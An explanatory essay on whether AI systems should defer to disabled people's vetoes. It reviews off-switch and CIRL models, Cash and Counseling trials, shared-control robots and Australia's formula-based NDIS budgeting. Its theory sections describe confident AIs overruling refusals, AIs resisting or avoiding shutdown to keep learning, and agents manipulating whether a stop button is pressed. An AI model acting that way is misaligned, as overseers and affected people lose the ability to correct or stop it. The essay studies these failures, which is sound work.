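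Suppose the AI's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 1. The standard deviation measures how unsure the AI is. The numbers here and in the next example are invented for illustration.

| | Unsure AI (standard deviation 2) | Confident AI (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful, by the AI's estimate | 31% | 2% |
| Expected value of acting at once | 1 | 1 |
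| Expected value of deferring to someone who never errs | 1.40 | 1.004 |
| Value of deference | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Error rate above which the AI should not defer | 22% | 0.4% |

The last row allows for human error. If María chooses wrongly with probability *p*, the AI expects the better outcome with probability 1 − *p* and the worse one with probability *p*. For the unsure AI, these outcomes are worth 1.40 and −0.40 on average, so deferring is worth about 1.40 − 1.79*p*. It expects acting to be worth 1, so deferring is better only if *p* is below about 22 percent. For the confident AI, *p* must be below 0.4 percent, and hardly anyone is that reliable.

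Testimony can remove an AI's reason to accept a veto. An AI that has read millions of disabled people's reports should be more certain about what helps them, so it gains less by letting any one of them decide. It also interprets a refusal differently. Suppose two AIs, one unsure that its action would help and one confident that it would, both know that people err 10 percent of the time. When someone refuses, the unsure AI puts the chance of a mistake at 20 percent and accepts the refusal. The confident AI puts it at 83 percent and overrules the person.

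Learning about one person can instead make deference more valuable. If María's history lowered the AI's average estimate from 1 to 0.1 and left the standard deviation at 0.5, deference would be worth about 0.15 instead of 0.004, because the AI would no longer know whether the monitor was a good idea. But averaged over everything the AI might learn, more information either reduces the value of deferring to someone who never errs or leaves it unchanged.

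A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which would let the AI tolerate more mistakes. They still find that the AI's incentive to defer depends on how unsure it is and how well people choose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI dealing with an imperfect person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

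The AI also has to estimate how often a person errs, and disability can affect that estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, and add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". That distinction is sensible, but it leaves adults with intellectual disabilities or psychosis somewhere between the two. Perceval's doctors would have put his error rate very high. An AI that learned a similar opinion from medical records could overrule him even if it was quite unsure what was good for him.

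Mishearing has the same effect as a person's mistakes. Neth points out that an AI may misclassify "yes" as "no" over a noisy channel. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, a misclassification rate of just over 1 percent would make asking Alice worthless. Someone whose speech is hard for software to recognize, or who answers by moving their eyes, would therefore get less deference than a clear speaker with the same wishes.

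### When the AI is wrong about a minority

So far the AI's beliefs have been accurate. Now suppose the confident AI still believes the action is worth about 1 for nearly everyone, but its actual value is 1 for 85 percent of people and −3 for the other 15 percent. This kind of error is plausible because some of the simulations tested to date were least accurate for people far from the average.

| Policy | Average for the 85% | Average for the 15% | Average for everyone |
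|---|---|---|---|
| The AI always acts | 1 | −3 | 0.40 |
| Everyone has a veto and never errs | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Everyone has a veto and errs 10% of the time | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.72 |

A faultless veto adds 0.45 per person, about a hundred times the 0.004 that the AI expects. A veto that people misuse 10 percent of the time still adds 0.32, though the AI expects it to subtract about 0.10. On these numbers, the veto is worth having until people misuse it about 35 percent of the time, but the AI would give up on it at 0.4 percent.

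Because the AI is wrong about the minority, it also misreads their refusals. With a 10 percent error rate, only 39 percent of refusals in this population are mistakes, but the AI still puts the figure at 83 percent. To the AI, each refusal from the minority looks like a mistake by someone in the majority. More testimony from the majority would make this worse, because the AI would become more confident without learning anything about the people it has misjudged.

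The benefit of the veto depends on people being willing to use it. Suppose half of the minority went along with the action anyway, as the children at Roehampton pretended to do while their therapist was watching. The gain would fall from 0.32 to about 0.12.

If the AI's model is right, acting for everyone would be worth 1 per person, and a veto with a 10 percent error rate would reduce that to 0.90. Overruling people would then raise their welfare as the model measures it, although it might still wrong them. A designer who doesn't know whether the AI is right has to weigh the veto's loss of 0.10 if the AI is right against its gain of 0.32 if the AI is wrong. The veto is the better choice if there is more than about a 23 percent chance that the AI is wrong in this way.

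### Missing values and programming errors

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the best formal case against simple obedience. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to work out what she wants. The paper proves that if she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better for her by disobeying some of them. The worse her judgment, the more the robot can eventually help her by disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best actions available.

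They then simulated robots whose models left out some things people cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and in some cases the person would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. Similarly, a care system that tracks falls, sleep and medication, but not whether residents choose their own bedtimes, would treat a resident's repeated requests to stay up as repeated mistakes. UPIAS's complaint about fixed bedtimes fits this description well, and better data on falls and sleep would not have resolved it.

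Robots with irrelevant features in their models obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. So designers who aren't sure what matters to people should include more features rather than fewer. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model, given that order alone, would have led it to take the same action. If the model would often have led it to act differently, the robot probably has the wrong model and should keep obeying.

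*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this test can fail. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind these models. Suppose an AI records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's choices perfectly during the trial, then do the bad one. A care system might record "resident went to bed" both when a man asks for help and when staff put him there against his wishes. It could predict his bedtime very well and still be unable to tell whether staff had helped him or forced him.

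Carey's main example is a programming error. In 10 percent of cases, a wrong sign makes the AI count a large harm as a large benefit. In half of those cases the harm is real, and the person loses 50 points. This 5 percent chance lowers her average result by 2.5 points, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever she tells the AI to do. A shutdown command does not help her, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case, since it applies only when the AI's beliefs about her good include the truth.

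### Fully updated deference

In these models, an AI defers in order to learn, so it has no reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn. Critics of Russell's approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, against the agenda of Russell's center at Berkeley.

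*Updated deference* sets out the argument in detail. An AI may resist shutdown even if it knows that people understand its true goal better than it does, which would seem to be a reason to defer to them. It can do better by watching people until it has learned all it can about the goal and then pursuing the goal itself. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can act on what it learns later. Making people's behavior uninformative would not fix the problem, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to them either. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could remove, the AI simply acts on its average estimate.

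Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded a version of this point. In their game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about what is good for her. They wrote that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. A large collection of disabled people's testimony and a program that predicts a patient's treatment wishes are both sources of this kind.

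This isn't a problem if the AI's learning leads it to the truth. It becomes a serious problem if the AI starts from assumptions that no evidence will correct, because it will then finish learning, still be wrong, and have no reason to listen to anyone who objects.

### When the AI and the person know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person reasons perfectly. In one example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

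| Her system | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to 1.75, because she can infer from being asked that the program is the new one. So even with perfect goodwill on both sides, it can be best for the AI not to ask.

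Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person can tell the AI everything she knows, there is a best strategy in which the AI never defers. If the AI can tell her everything it knows, there is also a best strategy in which it always defers. When both can explain themselves fully, the two arrangements produce the same payoff, so the model gives no reason to prefer the AI's judgment to hers. An AI that knows more than María about strokes could give her the facts and leave the decision to her.

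Garber and colleagues construct cases between these extremes where the AI defers less after the person learns more, and others where it defers less after losing information itself. A better-informed AI therefore does not always defer less, but the researchers do not know how often such cases would arise in practice.

### What doubt, questions and fixed vetoes would repair

One reply is that the confident AI in the example was badly calibrated. If it had known that the action would harm 15 percent of people, without knowing which ones, it would have valued a faultless veto at 0.45 and deferred to people with error rates of up to about 35 percent. Proper doubt about its own model would fully solve the problem in this example. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more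 actions to choose from.

It is also hard to know how much doubt is justified. An AI can learn how often it is wrong about people who refuse only if it sometimes accepts their refusals and finds out what happens. Lorber's records had a similar gap, because the infants he chose not to treat died. And an AI can doubt only what its designers have represented as uncertain. *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that an AI in these models may be unsure which preferences a person has, but never doubts that preferences are the right way to describe what matters. It might be unsure whether a man prefers to go to bed at eight or nine without considering that he objects to anyone else setting the time.

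Asking each person what they want fixes a different problem, which is applying a group average to someone it doesn't fit. Watching people is often not enough to learn what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI can remain unsure of a person's goal even when she pursues it perfectly, because the same action may suit two goals. For example, a resident who is in bed at eight may like early nights or may have given up arguing for a later bedtime.

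How an AI responds to a refusal depends on how much weight it gives its earlier beliefs. Milli and colleagues compared ways a robot could infer a person's wishes from her orders. A robot that ignores its earlier beliefs and picks whichever wishes best explain her orders will follow her first order as long as some possible set of wishes would make it sensible. A robot that combines the order with its earlier beliefs may disobey it. If an AI has strong beliefs about disabled people, this difference could decide whether it accepts a disabled person's first refusal.

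Questions also take time, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that an AI that takes this into account will skip some of them. If the time spent asking subtracts 0.01 per person in the illustrative example, the unsure AI will still ask and the confident one won't, even when asking would actually add 0.44. Few people would want a robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, and someone who spells out answers letter by letter would want it even less. A standing right to say stop takes less of the person's time, because they have to speak only when something is wrong.

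The same essay finds that an AI working on many tasks may ignore an instruction to shut off, because staying on lets it learn what else the person might want. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this in the model by letting the person reject one proposal without ending the help. In care, for example, a woman whose only control over a robot is an off switch can't refuse a bath without also giving up help with breakfast.

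A veto fixed as a constraint applies even to an overconfident AI, because obedience doesn't depend on what the AI believes. In Carey's example, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command changed the person's expected score from a loss to a gain of 0.9 points. The expected loss returned when the AI could avoid the situations in which the command worked. A system that must obey the word "stop" might, for instance, do the disputed task while the resident is asleep. Carey therefore wants a small, separately checked shutdown module that the AI has no incentive to remove or avoid, even if the rest of its code has errors.

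Several recent designs try to provide this. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI five objectives in strict order: deference, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, the task itself. No gain on the task can then outweigh a refusal, and Nayebi proves that this works in the one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an AI's goal so that the AI accepts changes to that goal. The method works for any goal, while the off-switch result requires an AI that already aims at the person's good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests that training alone could plausibly make deference stable, if developers reward it and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown.

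Even a binding veto leaves the AI free to influence whether people use it. The theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that AI agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause a shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. The parents of infants with spina bifida had a formal veto, but most had no reason to use it after hearing the doctor's prognosis. Nayebi's requirement that the AI be truthful addresses part of this problem, though a selection of true facts can also mislead.

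A fixed veto also prevents the AI from overruling someone when that would help, as with the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an AI to obey shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, since the desirable behavior may vary by situation. Designers could use this approach to deny the veto to toddlers, or to people in the first hours after a severe injury. But somebody has to write the exceptions and decide who falls under them. If the AI decides that from its own estimate of a person's error rate, the people it misjudges could lose the veto meant to protect them.

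## Experiments on control: does the final say matter when the help is good?

In the off-switch models, a veto is valuable only because it prevents mistakes. People may also be happier or do better because they are in charge, even when someone else would have made the same choices for them. To test this, researchers need to keep the help roughly the same and vary who decides.

Suppose researchers ask 300 disabled people what help they want, from whom and when, then randomly divide them into three equal groups. The self-managing group runs its own help. The matched group gets exactly the help its members described, but an agency runs it and they can't change it. The third group gets the agency's usual service. If the matched group did better than the third group, better information would explain the gain. If the self-managing group did better still, the additional gain would be the effect of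 control. If the self-managing and matched groups did equally well, a program that accurately predicted people's wishes might do as well as letting them decide.

There may be no published trial with all three groups. The best large trials compared self-management with the usual service, so they mix the two effects.

### The Cash and Counseling trials

Medicaid usually pays agencies to send workers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Under a program called Cash and Counseling, people instead received a monthly allowance to hire their own workers, often including relatives, or to buy equipment. *Cash & Counseling* (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) evaluated the program in three states. Between 1998 and 2002, 2,008 adults enrolled in Arkansas, 1,755 in New Jersey and 1,818 in Florida, along with 1,002 children in Florida. The evaluators randomly offered half of them the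 allowance and left the other half with agency services.

Participants could choose and fire their workers, but a counselor reviewed each spending plan, and a bookkeeping service generally paid only for what the plan covered. The states set the size of each allowance, and the median was $313 a month in Arkansas and $1,097 in New Jersey. Some governments now set allowances partly by algorithm.

*Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Dale and colleagues, 2005) reported the adults' results after nine months. In each cell below, the first percentage is for people offered the allowance and the second is for people left with agency services.

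| Group | Very satisfied with care arrangements | Unmet need for help with daily living | Very satisfied with how they were spending their lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 18–64 | 71.0 / 41.9 | 25.8 / 41.0 | 43.4 / 22.9 |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 68.3 / 54.0 | 35.9 / 36.5 (not significant) | 55.5 / 37.0 |
| New Jersey, 18–64 | 51.9 / 35.0 | 46.1 / 54.5 | 37.5 / 21.0 |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 56.5 / 36.6 | 44.1 / 57.7 | 47.1 / 25.3 |
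| Florida, 18–59 | 68.2 / 48.0 | 26.7 / 33.8 | 63.5 / 50.2 |
| Florida, 60 and over | 50.0 / 46.9 (not significant) | 42.8 / 46.5 (not significant) | 35.9 / 27.9 |

These are large effects, especially since many people offered the allowance never received it. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 14.1 percent of those offered the allowance said that paid caregivers had neglected them, compared with 33.5 percent of those with agency services. But many needs remained unmet. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of participants and found continuing problems with health, people's surroundings and caregivers' need for relief.

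Older people in Florida gained much less. Among those who were offered the allowance and had paid help, only about four in ten were using the allowance to pay for that help. Florida's counselors thought anyone who needed a lot of help to write a spending plan would be unable to manage their own care, so they offered little help with the plans. Arkansas required its counselors to finish the plans within 45 days. The weak results in Florida are therefore poor evidence that control does not matter to older people, but they suggest that a right to decide does little for people who can't get help using it.

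Critics had expected untrained workers to cause injuries and illness. Carlson and colleagues compared 11 health measures, such as falls and bedsores, in each of the six adult groups. People offered the allowance did significantly better on 12 of the 66 comparisons and significantly worse on none. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences. One result outside those measures slightly favored agency services. After nine months, 96.9 percent of the younger Florida adults offered the allowance were alive and living outside hospitals and nursing homes, compared with 99.0 percent of those with agency services.

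Trial participants also reported whether their paid caregivers gave unwanted help, which is close to a measure of everyday paternalism. Between 26 and 43 percent of people in every group said yes, and the allowance made no significant difference. Letting people choose their caregivers apparently did not stop the unwanted help, perhaps because a daughter can be more considerate than an agency worker but just as sure that she knows best.

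### What differed besides control

The allowance got help to more people. At nine months, 94.5 percent of the younger Arkansas adults who were offered it had paid help, compared with 67.8 percent of those left with agencies, which often could not find enough workers. Some people may have been happier simply because they had help. Brown and colleagues report that the allowance group still did better after they accounted for how much of the expected benefit people received. This adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than the random one, because people who got their full benefit may have differed in other ways.

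More hours of care do not explain the results well. Older people in New Jersey who were offered the allowance received about eight more paid hours in two weeks but nearly 18 fewer unpaid hours. Younger adults in Arkansas averaged 23 paid hours in both groups, and those offered the allowance received 23 fewer hours in total, yet they were much more satisfied. (Three people with very high paid hours distorted the average for the agency group.)

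The trials also did not hold spending fixed. In the first year, Medicaid's personal care costs for adults were about twice as high with the allowance in Arkansas, and 15 to 16 percent higher for the equivalent services in Florida and New Jersey. Total Medicaid costs were 14 percent higher in Arkansas, 9 percent higher in Florida and a statistically insignificant 4 percent higher in New Jersey. By the second year, the difference in total costs had shrunk to an insignificant 5 percent in Arkansas but was about 12 percent in the other two states. Costs were higher with the allowance in Arkansas and New Jersey mainly because agencies delivered less care than they were supposed to. In Florida, counselors had raised many people's budgets while helping them plan.

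The hardest difference to interpret is who did the work. In Arkansas, about 79 percent of the older people who used the allowance to hire someone hired a relative. Across the three states, more than two-thirds of directly hired workers had already been caring for the person unpaid. A woman might be happier because her daughter now helps her wash and can afford to keep doing it, but an agency could have hired the daughter without giving the woman any control. The allowance may have worked because she knew whom to hire, as the information explanation holds, or because she could fire anyone who treated her badly, as the structural explanation holds. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a matched group, which the trials didn't have.

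It is also unclear how often the disabled person was in control. Participants could name a representative, such as a relative, to make decisions for them. Someone else answered 71 percent of the nine-month interviews about older people in Arkansas and 82.5 percent of those about younger adults in Florida, most of whom had developmental disabilities. The evaluators did not ask paid caregivers to rate the care. Among the other interviews in Arkansas, Carlson and colleagues found a smaller effect on satisfaction when someone else had answered, and no significant effect on unmet needs. In some families, the allowance may mainly have moved control from an agency to a parent.

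Everyone also knew which group they were in. People who had volunteered in the hope of an allowance and didn't get one were often very disappointed, which may have led some to rate their agency care more harshly. That could have inflated the effect on satisfaction, but is less likely to explain why people had fewer falls.

### Personal budgets in England

English studies of similar budgets found smaller benefits. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, describes a study by Glendinning and colleagues that found no significant differences in how people rated their own health. People with learning disabilities who were offered budgets reported somewhat worse health than the comparison group. The review also describes a study by Woolham and Benton, in which budget holders aged 64 or under were slightly better at everyday activities, but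 the difference wasn't significant.

*The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults* compared older people in England who received cash for their care with similar people whose services someone else managed. The study included 568 people. Those with cash were 20 percentage points less likely to have unmet needs. They reported a higher quality of life but also more symptoms of depression, and neither difference was significant. Because people were not assigned at random, those who took the cash may have been more organized or had more family nearby.

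Control over a budget therefore seems to affect people's satisfaction with their care more reliably than their health. That is reasonable for help with washing and meals, but a benevolent AI that counted only health would see little benefit in giving people that control.

### Robots that share control

Robots make it easier to change who steers while keeping the task the same. In 2012, Kim and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries use a robotic arm for three weeks, either steering it by hand or letting it work automatically. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), summarizing the study in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, report that the automatic mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. They do not describe the difference in satisfaction as significant.

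Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) studied robots that feed people who can't easily feed themselves. Collier and colleagues report that participants tended to prefer the versions that took more effort but gave them more control. *Control Without Control* (2026) concludes more cautiously from earlier work with disabled users that people with mobility impairments do not all prefer more robot autonomy, and that their preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behavior suits the situation.

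Collier and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 24 people from the general population, who used a joystick to guide a robotic arm toward objects such as a small can of tomato paste. The computer blended two commands:

arm's movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 1 the robot chose the whole direction. As α rose, the arm took a more direct path, but people's sense of agency fell. (Sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions control what happens.)

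The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick, so anyone could stop it by letting go, even at α = 1. People lost only the ability to steer, yet their sense of agency fell, which suggests that they wanted more from control than a way to stop the arm. A care system could likewise give every resident a working veto and still leave them feeling that someone else was running their day.

Other research is more favorable to automation. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) argues that steering a many-jointed robotic arm entirely by hand is often slow and impractical for people with limited movement. It concludes that shared control reduces errors, preserves people's sense of agency and satisfies them more than either manual or fully automatic control. Collier and colleagues also cite studies outside robotics in which automation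 increased people's sense of agency.

Part of the disagreement may be about what people give up. In the shared systems that the 2025 paper recommends, the person chooses the goal and has final authority, while the robot avoids obstacles and steadies the movement. Kim and colleagues compared only the two extremes. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, separates whether a robot is autonomous from who controls it. An autonomous robot can be programmed by its manufacturer or its user, and a steered robot can be steered by its user or a remote operator. A woman who programs her own robot to bring breakfast at ten has made the important decision, even if she never steers it.

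### Who chose the robot's purpose

In all these arm experiments, the person and the robot had the same goal, such as picking up the tomato paste. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a robot can be paternalistic in its purpose as well as in how it pursues that purpose. María objects mainly to the purpose. She doesn't want a machine reporting on her at all, so letting her steer it around the living room would not help much.

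Ghosh and colleagues look for ableist paternalism at three levels. The broadest is the difference in power between disabled users and the designers, clinicians and funders around them. The second is the design process, in which the designers, clinicians and funders decide what will count as a benefit to the user. The third is the robot's behavior with the user, for example when a robotic wheelchair overrides where someone wants to go. Their example of a design mistake is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impressive but impractical and leaves buildings as inaccessible as before.

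Their workshop paper sets out a framework for a future checklist and has no data, so it can't show how often such paternalism occurs. It does show that the laboratory studies leave out control over earlier decisions, because other people choose the robot, the task and the measure of success before a participant picks up the joystick. Cash and Counseling tested control at an earlier stage by letting people decide what kind of help to buy.

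### Trials of supported decision-making

Supported decision-making helps disabled people make their own decisions, whereas a guardian would decide for them. It could reduce the conflict between having good information and keeping control. But the evidence that it improves people's lives is weak. For people with intellectual disabilities, most evaluations have been small pilots without random assignment, and they usually measured outcomes such as confidence and satisfaction. People who volunteer for a pilot also often have unusually committed supporters.

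Psychiatry has larger trials of a related idea, the joint crisis plan. A patient and the clinical team, helped by an independent facilitator, agree on what should happen if the patient becomes seriously ill. In a trial of 160 people in England, Henderson and colleagues (2004) found that 13 percent of patients with a plan later had compulsory treatment, compared with 27 percent of the others. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 569 people and found almost no difference (18 percent compared with 20 percent).

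These plans gave clinicians the patient's testimony but let them override it. The larger trial is therefore evidence against the view that testimony alone will change what experts do, but only slight evidence, because some clinicians may never have looked at the plans. Neither trial shows what would have happened if the plans had been binding.

### People who would rather not decide

Only 6 to 10 percent of eligible adults enrolled in Cash and Counseling while the trials were open, and more than 30 percent of the adults offered the allowance had left within a year. They most often left because the allowance seemed too low, they were satisfied with their agency, or they had trouble being an employer. Some of this was not a free choice, since in each group about a third to a half of those who never hired a worker had tried to and failed.

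Those who benefited in the trials were therefore people who wanted more control. People who were content with an agency might have gained nothing from an allowance, and it would have been paternalistic to force them to take one for their own good.

In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) reviewed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that researchers often confuse making a decision with carrying it out alone. They would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They cite wheelchair users who sometimes preferred to have a carer do a task because using a device was not worth the effort. A person who makes that choice is still in charge, while one whose carer has been replaced by a device may be more independent but have less control.

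People could turn down the allowance and stay with their agency, or try it and go back. A person who delegates decisions to an AI on those terms keeps something close to a veto.

### When the decider knows much more

In the trials, the home care agencies' one advantage over the people they served was their workers' formal training and supervision. This made no difference on the health measures, though critics had expected it to matter. A person who needs help washing usually knows better than any agency how she likes it done. The robotic arm could calculate a straight line to the tomato paste better than its users could, but it had no other information about what was good for them.

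None of these experiments therefore tests a decision-maker that knows much more than the person about something important. If a system could predict María's second stroke days in advance and she ignored its warnings, having control might harm her far more than it harmed anyone in Arkansas. She might still prefer to have it, but nobody has measured how much health people would give up to keep the final say.

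## Deployed systems: decisions about disabled people by formula and AI

Several governments use software to decide how much help a disabled person gets at home. This software is far simpler than the AI in the off-switch models, and some of it does little more than add up questionnaire scores. But people depend on the results, and some have appealed or sued, so there is a public record of what went wrong. The most important details about each system are what information a person can enter, who can change the result, and what came to light when someone objected.

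### Australia's new way of setting support budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for personal care, therapy, equipment and other support for about 750,000 people. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, gives each participant a plan with a budget. Its staff already use software to draft plans, but they can change a draft before they approve it.

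In November 2025 the agency's managers explained a new method to several hundred staff in Queensland. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported what they described:

1. An assessor who works for the agency has a "guided semi-structured conversation" with the participant about the support they need.
2. The assessor adds a questionnaire about the participant's personal circumstances and surroundings, and further assessments if the participant needs something like home modifications.
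3. The assessor checks the information with the participant and anyone who represents them.
4. The information goes into an assessment tool called I-CAN, and software generates a budget.
5. Another official, called the delegate, accepts the assessment or orders a new one.

The delegate cannot change the budget. One staff member said it wasn't clear who would decide on funding. A director explained that the software's figure was "not a recommendation" and that the delegate would judge only whether the assessor had completed the assessment correctly.

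A participant can therefore provide a good deal of information and correct what the assessor records. But a manager told staff that they would not have to consider independent medical evidence, and one staff member worried about needs that the assessment might miss. Participants also have no say in how the software calculates funding from their answers. Suppose a woman has seizures at night and needs someone nearby. If the assessor forgot to record the seizures, she can point that out in the third step. If the assessor recorded them and the software still allowed too few hours, the delegate might agree with her but have no grounds for ordering another assessment, because the first one was correct.

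### The limit on appeals

Participants who disagree with a plan can ask the agency to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can currently change the plan. Managers told staff that, according to the agency's legal advice, under the new method the tribunal could only order another assessment and could not have anyone other than the agency do it.

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cite government material from January 2026 that treated the assessment as an input to the decision to approve a plan, not as a decision that a participant could appeal. Australia's Disability Representative Organisations said in a joint statement that the narrower scope for appeals added to their concerns about automation.

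A new assessment can fix some mistakes. If an assessor met a man with multiple sclerosis on one of his good days, a second interview might go differently. But if the formula gives too little weight to fatigue, every reassessment will repeat the error. A tribunal that can only order reassessments could agree with him every time and still be unable to help. If the tribunal could set its own figure, the agency would also learn how far off the original was.

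Many people use the current right of appeal. Lyons reports that people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency's decisions in the year to June 2025, 76 percent more than the year before. The decision changed in 73 percent of them. Staff made those decisions using software they could override, so the figures are not evidence against the new method. If anything, they show that officials with discretion also make many decisions that are changed on appeal.

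The 73 percent figure can't be applied to all the agency's decisions, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a good case and have the energy, and often the help, to pursue it. The table below compares two imaginary agencies that each make 100,000 decisions. For simplicity, the tribunal corrects every wrong decision that reaches it and upholds every right one.

| | Agency that is wrong 10% of the time | Agency that is wrong 40% of the time |
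|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 1,000 (10% of them) | 1,000 (2.5% of them) |
| Appeals against right decisions | 360 (0.4% of them) | 360 (0.6% of them) |
| Share of appeals that change the decision | 74% | 74% |

Both agencies face 1,360 appeals and have to change the same share of decisions, though one is wrong four times as often. To tell them apart, someone would have to check decisions that nobody appealed, for example by asking outside experts to redo a random sample. In real cases, a decision may also change because of new evidence or a compromise. People with no family or advocate are probably among the least likely to appeal, so mistakes about them are less likely to show up in the figures.

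### The agency's case for consistency

An agency spokesperson told Lyons, "It is not an automated system," and said trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. The agency expects the new method to reduce human error and make plans more consistent. It also wants to spare participants the time and money they now spend on medical reports.

These are real benefits. When staff have discretion, two people with similar needs can get different budgets because one had a more generous planner or could afford better reports. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026), some respondents to a public consultation in early 2026 described the harm that inconsistent or inaccurate funding decisions already cause.

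Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, reply that human involvement makes a system less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. As the briefing describes the system, nobody the participant meets can change the software's output, though a skilled assessor can improve the information entered into it.

The agency could keep decisions largely consistent without making the formula binding. It could publish the formula's figure and let both staff and the tribunal depart from it if they gave written reasons. Frequent departures of the same kind would then show where the formula needed correcting. This would cost more and bring back some inconsistency, but the agency would find out about its mistakes.

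### What the 2026 law and the draft rules say

The Australian Parliament passed a law on 19 August 2026 that changes many parts of the scheme, and the governor-general signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The law lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to take official actions, including some decisions. Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) lists the four sections of the scheme's main act that this power covers. Three concern claims and payments, and the agency handles more than 660,000 of these a day. The fourth concerns the existing kind of plan, where the programs' stated purpose is to sort supports into groups.

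The sections on the new planning method are not on the list. The memorandum says the government has more work to do before deciding whether and how to automate that planning. The minister can add sections later, though Parliament can block the addition.

When a decision requires judgment, the law lets a program make it only by following written rules. Each rule must state circumstances a computer can check and the outcome that always follows from them. For example, a program might approve cheap equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A human decides any case the rules don't cover.

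The agency must publish these rules at least seven days before adopting them. The government added this requirement in July after feedback from disabled people and others, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). If the agency already has to notify someone of a decision, the notice must mention that a program made it, but the decision stands even if the agency forgets to include this.

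Ordinary rights of review still apply to decisions made by a program. The chief executive can also replace a wrong result but cannot delegate that power to staff. Brennan and colleagues, commenting on the bill as first introduced, warned that participants would have to approach the chief executive as supplicants and could not compel an answer. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the last amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), includes none on automation.

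According to a note on what the law does not cover, the agency needs no special authority for a program that only helps a human decide, for instance by doing calculations or recommending an outcome. This may be the most important passage for the new plans, because software could work out every budget and an official could sign each one without planning ever being listed as an automated decision. The NDIS now promises that trained staff, not automated systems, will continue to approve plans. The promise does not cover whether those staff may change the amount, and according to the 2025 briefing they could not.

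Draft planning rules have not settled this either. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a summary published for consultation in August, says that participants will receive a report of their assessment. If they have concerns, the agency will talk with them about whether they need another assessment. It will then calculate a budget across 18 categories of support, basing some amounts on hours of support and others on quotes, benchmarks or fixed rules. The summary says that details of the calculations will follow later in 2026, after more testing.

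Participants would gain some control over their spending, because they could shift much of the money from one kind of support to another without asking. The Cash and Counseling trials give good reason to expect participants to like this, but they are not evidence about a formula that sets the amount too low.

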